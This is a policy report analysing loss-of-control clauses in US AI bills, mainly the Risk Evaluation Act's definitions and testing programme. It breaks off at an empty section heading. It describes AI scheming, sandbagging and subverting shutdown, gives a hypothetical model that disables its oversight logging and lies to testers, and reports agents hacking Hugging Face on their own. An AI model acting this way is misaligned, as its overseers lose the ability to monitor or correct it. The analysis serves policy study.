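# Loss-of-Control Provisions in AI Bills Sponsored by Populist Legislators

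## The risk, the sponsors and the kinds of provision

Since 2025, several Republican senators with a record of attacking large technology companies have sponsored bills on artificial intelligence (AI), usually with Democratic partners. One bill would require developers to submit their most powerful models for government testing. Others would let people sue AI companies for harm, protect singers' voices from imitation, or keep companion chatbots away from children. During the same period, AI safety advocates were warning members of Congress about a more specific risk, that an AI system might escape the control of the company that built it. The bills' clauses differ in whether they address this risk and, if they do, in whether they have advanced through Congress.

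### Loss of control and the warning about it

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intent of its makers or operators and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. The usual explanation of how this could happen is misalignment, a mismatch between the system's goals and those its makers intended. Developers train modern systems by rewarding behaviour that scores well on some measure, rather than by writing out goals line by line. A system can therefore end up pursuing the measure, or something close to it, instead of what the developers had in mind.

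In the summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked another technology company, Hugging Face. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task on a computer without a person directing each step.) Two members of the House, the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, cited the incident when they announced a bill on rogue agents that September. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that they took it as an example of how AI systems can launch cyberattacks on their own, without humans noticing or intervening.

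The agents may have been misaligned, meaning that they were willing to do things their developers did not want. Agents rewarded for completing a task may come to treat a break-in at another company as one more way to complete it. If nobody noticed or intervened during the attack, as the two congressmen's account suggests, then control also failed, at least for a while.

The warning that advocates wanted legislators to adopt is about systems far more capable than these. They argue, roughly, that companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at most tasks, but that nobody can reliably give such a system exactly the goals its makers intend. A capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to hide them and resist shutdown, because being discovered or shut down would interfere with achieving them. Researchers call this scheming, which means that an AI system deceives its designers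 or operators, for example by hiding its abilities or undermining oversight. The makers might then be unable to stop the system, and the harm could extend to human extinction. The argument does not depend on a criminal, a foreign enemy or even a careless engineer.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, asked whether anyone wants a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". Associated Press' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes him alongside Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thought "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path. Sanders wanted a ban, but other advocates asked for less. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that lobbies on emerging technology, backed a bill under which developers would submit advanced systems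 for testing before release. According to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, the group expected the tests to look for weaponisation and loss of control. The group's president, Brad Carson, argued that if Silicon Valley is right about what it is building, Congress needs to get serious about oversight.

Many people in Washington reject the warning about loss of control. According to WLRN, President Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and said that industry leaders who ask for regulation are asking for their own bankruptcy. House Speaker Mike Johnson took a softer line, saying that Congress should not rush AI legislation. The rest of this report covers how legislators responded to the warning and does not depend on who is right about the danger.

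Message fidelity is how accurately others restate the original warning about loss of control in speeches and bills. Three elements of that warning seem essential: the problem starts with the system's own behaviour, it can happen without anyone intending it, and the people in charge may be unable to correct it. A senator who warns that reckless companies will release dangerous products conveys the alarm but attributes the danger to a different cause. Someone who hears only that version would reasonably conclude that careful companies pose no problem, which is nearly the opposite of what the advocates believe.

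### The sponsors

Josh Hawley, Republican of Missouri, is the central figure. The other most important Republican is Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, mainly because of a draft package that combines rules on advanced AI with child safety and preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law). Commentators often call both populists. The term is used neutrally here to mean a legislator who presents AI policy as a defence of ordinary people against large technology companies.

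Hawley fits that description well. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, a hostile survey from a libertarian magazine, notes that he wants to ban driverless cars to protect unionised truck drivers, and lists bills of his on copyrighted training data, job losses from automation and children's use of companion chatbots. He also treats AI executives' alarm as another reason to distrust them. When they called for regulation in September 2026, he objected to any antitrust exemption for their companies and to any role for them in writing the rules, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports.

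Blackburn is harder to classify. Her attacks on technology companies fit the populist label, but much of her career has been conventionally conservative. As a state legislator in 2001 she helped defeat a state income tax, and in her 2026 campaign for governor she promised to "skinny up" the state budget, according to WPLN News' *Tennessee elects Blackburn as first female governor by thin margin* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Marsha Blackburn?* (2026) describes her as a close ally of Trump who entered public service in 1995 as head of Tennessee's film, entertainment and music commission. That background may explain as much of her interest in AI as populism does, since Tennessee's large music business gives the state its own reasons to worry about software that copies voices.

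The label has other weaknesses. Trump, the most successful populist of the period, dismisses the danger, so populism alone does not predict a politician's view of it. Sanders, who attacks the same companies from the left, takes the danger more seriously than most Republicans do. By the definition above, some of Hawley's Democratic partners would also count as populists, though reporters seldom call them that.

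Three of those partners recur. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut has joined Hawley on the most bills, among them the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up the government testing programme. Dick Durbin of Illinois sponsors the AI LEAD Act, a liability bill that Hawley co-sponsors, and the DEFIANCE Act, on sexual forgeries of real people. Chris Murphy, the other senator from Connecticut, co-sponsors Hawley's GUARD Act on chatbots and minors. Murphy also entered the argument over preemption in March 2026, when he co-sponsored a bill to undo Trump's executive order against state AI laws, as Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026) reports.

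A sponsor's party is a poor guide to what a clause does. According to Reason, Republican bills tend to regulate the development of the technology, while Democratic bills tend to target individuals who misuse it. There is some truth to this, but Durbin's liability bill would apply to developers, Hawley's bill on minors concerns who uses a chatbot, and both bills have Republican and Democratic sponsors.

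### How a Senate bill advances or dies

A senator introduces a bill, and the Senate refers it to the committee that handles its subject. Nothing obliges the committee to do anything more. The Risk Evaluation Act, for instance, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Hawley introduced it, 29 September 2025, according to the text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). (AGORA is a public database of AI laws and bills, about which more below.)

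If the chair is interested, the committee may hold a hearing, where members question witnesses. A hearing draws attention to a subject but does not change any bill's formal position. That position can change at a markup, a meeting where members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. Members can add, narrow or remove clauses at this stage, so the text that leaves a committee can differ a good deal from what entered it.

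The majority leader largely decides what reaches the floor, so sponsors lobby their own leaders. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in mid-September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The quicker of two ways to pass a bill on the floor is unanimous consent, under which the Senate passes it without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The DEFIANCE Act passed the Senate this way in January 2026. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a single Republican objection that autumn stopped an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, Democrat of Virginia, while two of his other bills, on health care cybersecurity and on customer service at the tax authority, passed the Senate.

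The slow route needs floor time and, in practice, 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, because it takes that many to end debate on most bills. A bill that passes the Senate must also pass the House of Representatives in identical words and get either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

A Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end of it expires. The 119th Congress, in which the senators introduced all the bills named so far, ends on 3 January 2027. To continue after that, a sponsor must reintroduce the bill with a new number and a new referral, and earlier votes don't carry over. The change of Congress matters more than usual because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new majorities at 259 or more to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.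 A contested bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so it will still need at least four Republican votes. Blackburn and Durbin are also leaving the Senate. Durbin did not run again, and Blackburn won the governorship of Tennessee and leaves in January. She intends to keep her seat until she takes the oath as governor, which lets her choose her own interim successor.

Sponsors attach many of these provisions to a bill that Congress feels it has to pass, especially the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law on military policy, rather than introducing them as standalone bills. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examines 147 AI-related enactments between January 2020 and March 2025 and finds that most came from these defence acts. If a clause has a powerful opponent, attaching it to a larger bill may be the only realistic way to get it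 into law, but people other than its sponsor then negotiate its wording.

### A rule for sorting the clauses

A bill's title and press releases are unreliable guides to its contents, so it is better to classify each clause by what triggers it. The trigger may be the AI system's own behaviour, a fault of the company, the system's output or the user's age. A residual class covers everything else, mostly weaponisation, jobs and national security.

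| Kind of provision | What must go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-control provision | The AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, whatever the company or the user wanted | A system subverts its own shutdown mechanism (Risk Evaluation Act) |
| Misconduct provision | A company is negligent, reckless or deceitful, or takes data unlawfully | A developer trains on copyrighted work without permission (AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act) |
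| Content provision | The system produces forbidden material | Someone makes a sexual forgery of a real person (DEFIANCE Act) |
| Minors provision | The user is under a stated age | A company offers a child an AI companion (GUARD Act) |
| Residual | Something else | An employer replaces staff with AI (AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act) |

Weaponisation goes in the residual class because the danger comes from the user. A chatbot that helps a terrorist make a weapon is doing what it was asked, and a perfectly obedient system would make the problem worse. In a loss-of-control case, the system does something nobody asked for. Legislators often name the two dangers together, as Americans for Responsible Innovation did in its statement, but a safeguard against one may do little about the other.

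The rule needs a small adjustment for laws that require tests before release, because the duty to test applies before anything has gone wrong. The Risk Evaluation Act imposes this duty on any developer whose system took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The threshold is a proxy for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A testing clause counts as a loss-of-control provision if it requires testers to look for unintended behaviour by the system.

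One clause may need two labels. Take this invented one:

> If a developer's AI system disables a shutdown control, and the developer learns of this and does not notify the Secretary within three days, the developer shall pay a civil penalty.

The clause applies only if the system disables the control, which may happen even if nobody wanted it to, and the company keeps quiet about it. The clause is therefore both a loss-of-control provision and a misconduct provision.

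Small edits change how the provision is classified. If a committee cuts the part about notification and requires the developer to suspend any system that disables a shutdown control, the system's behaviour alone triggers the duty. The developer has to comply however careful it has been, and only the loss-of-control label still applies. If the committee instead makes a developer pay for damage whenever it has designed its system recklessly, the result is a misconduct provision. The developer might still be sued over a runaway agent, but it might also be sued over an ordinary defective product, and it would owe nothing if it had taken every reasonable precaution, even if its system could not be stopped. This may well be a good law, and perhaps an easier one to enforce, but it no longer covers the warning's central possibility, that control can fail without anyone being at fault.

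The same method applies to the other classes. A ban on sending sexual material to users under 18 is both a content provision and a minors provision, because it applies only when the material is sexual and the user is a minor.

### Three senses of survival

It is tempting to ask simply whether the warning survived in Congress, but that runs together three things that often come apart.

Textual survival means the warning appears in a bill's operative clauses, which have legal effect, and not only in its preamble or publicity. Survival in a package means a loss-of-control provision keeps its force when negotiators merge it into a larger bill. Legislative survival means a provision advances through hearings, committee votes, floor votes and enactment.

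A provision can survive in one of these senses but not another because different people control each stage. Textual survival takes only one senator and a competent drafter, who can write the warning into a bill in an afternoon without anyone else's agreement. Survival in a package depends on the negotiators, who may care mainly about some other part of it. Legislative survival requires the support of a committee chair and the majority leader, either 60 votes or unanimous consent in the Senate, and then the approval of the House and the president. A sponsor can therefore state the warning faithfully in a bill that never gets a hearing. A bill can also advance without addressing loss of control. The DEFIANCE Act passed the Senate, but it concerns forged sexual images, so its passage is not evidence of how senators regard loss of control.

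A provision can lose most of its force in a larger package even as it appears to succeed. Suppose negotiators replace the penalty in the invented clause with an instruction that the Secretary study systems that disable shutdown controls. The words about shutdown would remain, the larger bill might even become law, and a sponsor could claim a victory, but no developer would have to do anything. Congress's past enactments make this outcome plausible. Most of the 147 enactments in the Emerging Technology Observatory's analysis commissioned studies, funded or assessed AI work, convened people or called for further governance documents, and very few put concrete requirements on AI systems.

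### AGORA's coding, and what sorting cannot show

Researchers had been classifying AI legislation for some time before these bills. The most thorough attempt is the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA), which the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University launched in 2024 with partners at Purdue. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues sort its 77 codes into five groups: the risk factors a document governs, the harms it addresses, its governance strategies, its incentives for compliance and the sectors it applies to. Risk factors are properties of a system, such as bias or insecurity, and harms are what may result from them, such as injury or financial loss.

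AGORA's practice supports the rule above on several points. Its annotators consider only operative text, so they ignore concerns that appear only in a preamble. They divide large packages into their separate parts and usually tag a document segment by segment, so one striking clause does not affect how the rest of the bill is tagged.

AGORA's relevant risk codes are detailed enough for a survey of all AI law but too broad for tracing one warning through several bills. The codes follow the categories of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency. Reliability covers whether a system performs normally under expected conditions, and safety covers possible damage to life, health, property or the environment. A clause about a diagnostic tool that misses tumours and a clause about a system that resists shutdown could both fall under those two headings.

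AGORA also differs in how it treats definitions. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, annotators tag each segment on its own, without following cross-references or looking up defined terms. Bills often put the important words in the definitions or in cross-referenced sections. For example, the testing section of the Risk Evaluation Act refers to "adverse AI incidents", but only the definitions show that these include loss-of-control scenarios and scheming. Asking what must go wrong therefore works only if the reader looks up such terms.

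Labels for whole documents can mislead too. Section 4 of the Risk Evaluation Act requires developers to take part in the testing programme, forbids them to deploy a system unless they do, and sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. AGORA marks the Act as applying primarily to the government, and its short summary describes the programme without mentioning any duty on companies. The entry carries a notice that its summary and tags still await a second editor's review.

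AGORA is also not meant for tracking how a clause changes. The Emerging Technology Observatory says that archiving and comparing successive versions of a bill is not a current priority, but checking whether a clause survives in a legislative package requires that comparison. The database also leaves out laws of general application, such as ordinary tort law, under which people may already be able to sue an AI company. A misconduct provision that looks new in the database may therefore add less to existing law than it seems to.

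AGORA's coding, unlike a lone reader's, has been tested for consistency. Arnold and colleagues gave 21 documents to two separate teams and compared the codes. The teams scored 0.83 overall on Gwet's AC1, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance (1 is perfect), but scores for individual codes ranged from 0.43 to 1. Even trained people with a written codebook disagreed considerably about some categories. There is no reason to expect a rule about what must go wrong to do better in borderline cases, and a clause with two plausible labels should usually get both.

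Machine coding can cover many documents, but it introduces its own distortions. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, used a language model to rate roughly 1,000 AGORA documents against its list. Security weaknesses, governance failure and lack of robustness were among the most widely covered risks, while risks specific to frontier AI tended to be underrepresented. The project warns that the model tended to overstate coverage in documents that used governance language. That bias would inflate the counts, so the low coverage of frontier risks is probably real. The finding at least suggests that a bill with an explicit definition of loss of control was unusual.

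No coding scheme, manual or automated, can identify a sponsor's motives. A senator may put a loss-of-control clause in a bill because the danger frightens him, because an adviser had a draft ready, or because it gives him another way to act against companies he dislikes. Another may fully share the fear but choose a liability rule because courts know how to handle negligence. Hawley, for example, introduced a bill that defines a loss-of-control scenario in seven parts, but a year later, at a hearing on 30 September 2026, he said he did not know whether the talk of an existential threat was accurate.

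## What the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act says

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, is a short bill. It contains a statement of purpose, definitions, a section imposing duties on AI developers and a section setting up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced it two years after publishing a much broader plan for regulating AI, which contained nothing about loss of control.

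### The 2023 framework

In 2023 Blumenthal chaired the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. That June Hawley circulated his own outline, which Axios' *Scoop* (2023) describes as focused on "corporate guardrails". A week later the two senators introduced a bill to stop AI companies from using Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023) cites deepfakes, lifelike false images of real people, as an example of the harm they had in mind.

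In July the subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists known for warning about loss of control. According to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Hawley asked them about Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, supply chain security and the offshoring of AI-related jobs.

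The framework followed on 8 September. Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation* (2023) reports that Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI and hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. Its main provision, in the text from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, was a licensing requirement. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence they would need their own programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting, and the body could audit the companies.

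The rest of the framework addressed most of the AI issues then under debate. Victims could sue AI companies for privacy breaches, civil rights violations and other harms, and Section 230 would not shield the companies. Export controls would keep advanced models and hardware from China and Russia. Providers would watermark deepfakes, and a public database would record significant incidents. Consumers would get notice when AI made decisions about them, a right to human review, and control over their personal data. The framework would also strictly limit generative AI involving children.

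Under the sorting rule, these are mostly provisions on misconduct, content and minors. No clause concerns a system that acts against its makers' intent. The framework's examples of "safety brakes" are notice to consumers and human review of decisions, rather than ways to stop a runaway system.

The 2025 bill kept the framework's testing before release, its focus on the most capable general-purpose models and some federal monitoring of AI's effects on jobs. The framework would have had companies test their own models as a condition of the licence, whereas the bill has the Energy Department test them. Hawley and Blumenthal dropped the independent body, the audits, the private lawsuits, the Section 230 clause, the export controls, the watermarks, the public database and the limits on children's use, though separate bills took up some of these. The bill does not require a licence, but the Secretary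 of Energy must send Congress recommendations on licensing.

The senators adopted the advocates' description of the danger but left out most of the enforcement tools that the Center for AI Policy had wanted. Its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* had urged lawmakers to enact five parts of the 2023 plan: licences for advanced models, mandatory safety practices, assessments of the AI landscape by an oversight body, liability for developers, and controls on the spread of advanced AI. Only the assessments made it into the bill in recognisable form, and the Energy Department would carry them out.

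### Which systems and companies the bill covers

The bill applies to "advanced" AI systems, meaning those that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. An operation here is an elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. A leading AI chip of the early 2020s could perform roughly 10^15 of them a second at its peak, so ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need

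10^26 ÷ (10^4 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds,

or about 116 days, to reach the threshold. Only a developer with a very large computing budget can do this.

The bill's duties apply to any AI system above a threshold of computing power, regardless of its abilities. MeriTalk's report on the bill's introduction gives systems "that may attain superintelligence" as an example of what the bill covers, but the definition doesn't depend on that potential. The Secretary may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if a joint resolution of Congress approving it becomes law. This is an unusually tight limit on the department, because federal agencies can normally issue rules that stand unless Congress objects.

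A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The definition includes taking steps to start a training run, so the bill may cover a company that has not yet finished a model. Deploying a system means releasing it, selling it or otherwise giving people access to it outside the developer's custody. This includes publishing an open-source model but not using a model only inside the company that built it.

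The Act uses an older definition of AI, which covers technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Technology Policy Institute's *We Need a New Definition of AI* questions what that phrase means for a language model. The objectives might be the user's prompts or the loss function, which is the score that developers train the model to reduce. The phrase also fits poorly in a bill about systems whose goals differ from the ones people chose. The sensible reading is that people gave the system some objective, even if it now pursues another, because otherwise a badly misaligned system would not count as AI.

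### Loss of control, scheming and superintelligence

Under section 3 of the bill's official text, a loss-of-control scenario is one in which an AI system does any of the following:

- (A) acts against the instructions or programming that its designers or operators gave it;
- (B) departs from rules they established;
- (C) changes "operational rules or safety constraints without authorization";
- (D) operates outside the scope they intended;
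- (E) pursues goals other than those they intended;
- (F) subverts the mechanisms for overseeing it or shutting it down; or
- (G) behaves in some other unpredictable way, "so as to be harmful to humanity".

Most of this matches the warning. Every item on the list begins with the system's behaviour, regardless of whether the company was careless or the user malicious. The clause about unintended goals is close to the usual definition of misalignment, and the clause about shutdown describes what advocates fear a misaligned system would do next.

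The definition is looser on the third element of the warning, that the people in charge may be unable to correct the system. Only the shutdown clause deals directly with their ability to intervene. For example, an agent meant to edit one folder might also edit a second, but stop as soon as an engineer tells it to. This would satisfy (D) because the agent operated outside its intended scope, although nobody lost control of it in the ordinary sense. The definition also doesn't require harm, except in the catch-all at the end.

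MeriTalk's summary of the definition lists five of the seven items. It omits unauthorised changes to the system's rules and, more importantly, the pursuit of unintended goals. Someone who read only the summary would learn that the bill covers systems that break rules or resist shutdown, but might miss the usual explanation for why a system would do so.

The bill defines scheming separately, as behaviour by an AI system "to deceive human designers or operators", which includes hiding its true capabilities and objectives and attempting to subvert oversight or shutdown. The definition overlaps with that of loss of control, but scheming can occur before control is lost. For example, a model is scheming if it deliberately does badly on a test of its hacking ability so that its developer will think it harmless. An unsuccessful attempt to disable a shutdown mechanism can also count, if it is part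 of a deception. The deception must be aimed at designers or operators, so a chatbot that lies to a customer is probably not scheming under the bill.

The third definition is of artificial superintelligence. A system qualifies only if it has all of the following characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

1. It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
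2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, including decision-making, learning and adapting.
3. It may be able to change or improve itself independently, in ways that might plausibly let it get around human control, which poses substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

The language about easy modification closely resembles a phrase in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at certain risky tasks, as quoted in a slide presentation for a Colorado General Assembly task force. Both phrases are presumably meant to stop a developer from avoiding the definition by leaving out a feature that anyone could add later.

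People usually use "superintelligence" for AI that is far better than humans at nearly everything. The second characteristic sets a lower bar, since matching humans across most domains is enough. The third narrows the definition, because a system vastly more capable than any person would not be a superintelligence under the bill if it had no plausible way around human oversight. Since the definition includes the possibility of losing control, any clause about preventing superintelligence is also about loss of control.

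### Adverse AI incidents

The definition of a loss-of-control scenario has no effect by itself. It feeds into the term "adverse AI incident", which covers an incident that involves:

- (A) a loss-of-control scenario;
- (B) a risk that a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organisation or another adversary of the US government will weaponise the system;
- (C) a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure;
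- (D) a significant erosion of "civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets";
- (E) scheming; or
- (F) an attempt to carry out any of these.

This list combines the advocates' concerns with more familiar ones. Power stations and foreign enemies are standard subjects of national security legislation, and competition and jobs are common themes in populist criticism of Big Tech. Because the item on competition and jobs joins its three parts with "and", a literal reader could argue that AI must erode all three before an incident occurs, though the sponsors probably did not intend this.

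The bill's explicit warning about loss of control is in the parts with legal effect, specifically the definitions and the instructions to the Energy Department. The opening "sense of Congress" refers to AI advancing towards human-level abilities and lists risks to national security, public safety, competitiveness, civil liberties and labour markets, but it does not mention loss of control. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, gives the senators' own description of the bill as a programme to track concerns about "national security, civil liberties, and labor protections".

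The seven-part definition of loss of control is connected to those instructions only through the term "adverse AI incident." Outside the definitions, the bill uses that term once, where it tells the department to test systems for the likelihood of such incidents. If a committee deleted that reference, the definition would remain in the bill but have no effect. Blackburn later reused the bill's text in a larger package, where negotiators could make such an edit. The definitions of scheming and superintelligence are a little more secure because those terms also appear in the instructions for the department's plan to Congress.

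### How the programme would work

Section 4 requires every covered developer to participate in the Energy Department's programme. The developer must also provide, when the Secretary requests them, the materials needed to run it. These may include:

- the system's underlying code;
- the data used to train it;
- its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets and that largely determine how the system behaves;
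- the "interface engine" or other implementation of the system; and
- detailed information about its training and architecture.

The department would hold some of the industry's most valuable trade secrets, because anyone with a model's weights and the code to run it can in effect run a copy.

The timing of these demands is less clear. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a mostly enthusiastic analysis from a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, criticises the bill for not requiring disclosure before training begins or before companies use a system internally. Developers indeed don't have to volunteer information at those stages. But the Secretary can request materials from any covered developer, including someone taking steps to start a training run, so the department could arguably ask for information well before release if it knew whom to ask.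 A company might reply that an advanced system is one that "was trained" above the threshold, and that a half-trained model does not yet qualify.

The bill bars anyone from deploying an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying with the duties to participate and provide materials. Violators face a fine of at least $1 million for each day of the violation, with no maximum. The same penalty applies to withholding materials, so a developer that keeps its model in-house can still be fined if it refuses a request for them.

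The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme, which would offer "standardized and classified" testing. Part of the testing would imitate jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. The department's red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, would have expertise comparable to that of sophisticated malicious actors. Where feasible, the department would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties and "blind" model evaluations. The bill doesn't define "blind", but the word normally means that testers don't know whose model they are examining, or that the developer doesn't know the questions in advance.

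The verb "offer" is slightly puzzling in a mandatory programme. The bill never defines participation, so a developer could try to argue that it must register and hand over materials but may decline the tests. The more natural reading of the two sections together is that participation includes testing.

Afterwards the department gives participants a formal report identifying the risks it evaluated and the relevant safety measures. It also develops recommended containment protocols, contingency plans and ways to reduce the risks it found. Developers have no duty to follow these recommendations.

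Under the bill, a company that complies with the programme can release a model even if testing finds that it schemes or subverts oversight. Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, wants to sell access to it, and gives the department everything it requests. During a test, the model switches off the software that records its actions, then tells the testers that the recording is still running. The department reports a loss-of-control scenario, because the model subverted oversight, and scheming, because it deceived people. The company can read this report and release the model anyway without breaking any rule in the bill. If the model had behaved perfectly but the company had refused to hand over its weights, the company could not release it and would owe at least $1 million a day.

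Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary must also send Congress a detailed plan for federal oversight of advanced AI. If the programme opens at its 90-day deadline, that leaves about nine months for testing and writing. The plan must summarise test results and describe trends in several behaviours, including scheming, self-replication (a system making copies of itself) and automated AI development. It must recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and regulatory structures, and outline proposals for automatic, continuous monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. Such monitoring could eventually let the government see who is training a large model before the developer announces it.

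In the plan, the Secretary must also propose ways for regulation to keep pace with algorithmic efficiency, as developers learn to build equally capable models with fewer operations. A system that needed more than 10^26 operations in one year might need fewer a few years later, and a fixed computing threshold would no longer cover it. The plan must also suggest any new office, agency or funding that permanent oversight would need, and assess whether the systems tested could exceed human oversight, approach superintelligence or pose existential risks.

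The Secretary must update the plan at least once a year. The programme ends seven years after enactment unless Congress renews it. The bill does not separately repeal the developers' duties at that point, but developers would no longer have a programme to participate in.

### Sorting the incidents and activities

The table applies the sorting rule to the six kinds of adverse incident and the eight activities that section 5 assigns to the programme. Because an item can have two labels, the column totals add up to more than 14.

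| Clause | Loss of control | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Incident A: loss-of-control scenario | Yes | No |
| Incident B: weaponisation by an adversary | No | Yes |
| Incident C: threat to critical infrastructure | No | Yes |
| Incident D: erosion of liberties, competition and labour markets | No | Yes |
| Incident E: scheming | Yes | No |
| Incident F: attempt at any of the above | Yes | Yes |
| Activity 1: testing for the likelihood of adverse incidents | Yes | Yes |
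| Activity 2: testing against jailbreaks, with red teams | No | Yes |
| Activity 3: third-party assessments and blind evaluations | No | Yes |
| Activity 4: report to the developer | Yes | Yes |
| Activity 5: recommended containment and mitigation | Yes | Yes |
| Activity 6: evidence for standards and regulation | Yes | Yes |
| Activity 7: helping Congress assess superintelligence and loss of oversight | Yes | No |
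| Activity 8: options for preventing or managing superintelligence | Yes | No |
| **Total out of 14** | **9** | **10** |

Nine of the 14 clauses are at least partly about loss of control, and four of those are only about it. None of the 14 is a misconduct, content or minors provision, although much of the 2023 framework fell into those classes.

Several of these labels are debatable. The developer's report, the containment advice and the evidence for standards are labeled loss-of-control only because they draw on tests that look for it. If each clause had to mention the danger, directly or through a defined term, those three would lose the label and the count would fall from nine to six. The infrastructure clause could gain the label, because an AI system acting on its own might well threaten the power grid. But the clause applies equally to a criminal using an obedient system, and a threat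 from a system acting on its own would also be a loss-of-control scenario anyway. Testing against jailbreaks is in the residual column because a jailbreak begins with a user.

The table omits the duties in section 4 because they relate to loss of control only through the tests, which must look for unintended behaviour as well as other dangers. A developer is fined for failing to cooperate or for releasing a model without having cooperated, not for any finding about the model's behaviour.

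### Binding duties and recommendations

Private companies must participate, provide materials on request, and not deploy until they have done both. The remaining duties fall on the Secretary of Energy, who must run the tests and write the reports. This may be why AGORA classifies the bill as applying mainly to the government. Almost everything the Secretary's work produces is advisory.

Press coverage made the bill sound stricter than it is. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that a model could not reach consumers "until it meets the bill's required safety criteria", but the bill has no safety criteria, and the department cannot approve or reject a model. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* more accurately reports that systems would be held back until their developers show compliance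 with the programme, if compliance is understood as cooperation. The ban on release before testing is easy to mistake for a licensing system, under which the government could refuse a release.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) reaches a different conclusion from the same text. It notes that the bill provides no new funding and accepts that the Energy Department would gain no formal power to regulate AI, but argues that mandatory disclosure backed by a penalty is "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into an active one. The description seems right, since a company that must surrender its weights or pay at least $1 million a day is regulated in practice. The prediction is less certain, because stronger powers would need another act of Congress and the programme has an end date.

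Even the bill's limited duties would have gone beyond existing federal practice. By August 2026 the White House had a framework under Executive Order 14409 for reviewing frontier models before release, but *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) describes it as voluntary. In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal were still asking for a vote on their bill, and Solender links to the original 2025 text.

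The advisory part of the bill requires the programme to develop "proposed options for regulatory or governmental oversight, including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. This authorises the department only to draw up proposals. To seize a company or its models, the government would need some other legal authority, most obviously a new law. Reason is therefore wrong to interpret the clause as meaning that the department "would be allowed to nationalize the technology" if it judged adverse scenarios probable enough. Reason also misstates the condition, since the clause concerns the likely arrival of superintelligence, which is narrower than the likelihood of adverse incidents in general.

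The clause still has some practical value, because a federal department would have to work out in some detail how the government might take over an AI company, and officials with a written plan can act faster in a crisis. MIRI's analysis treats the mention of nationalisation as evidence that the sponsors take superintelligence seriously. But if the department concluded that superintelligence was likely within months, the bill would give it no power to halt a training run while Congress considered the options.

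## What the Risk Evaluation Act would catch and what it would miss

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, about nine months after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Risk Evaluation Act. The incident is a good test of the bill's text because nobody drafted the bill with it in mind. Two hypothetical cases, a capable model just under the computing threshold and a harmless software bug, show other weaknesses.

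### The Hugging Face intrusion

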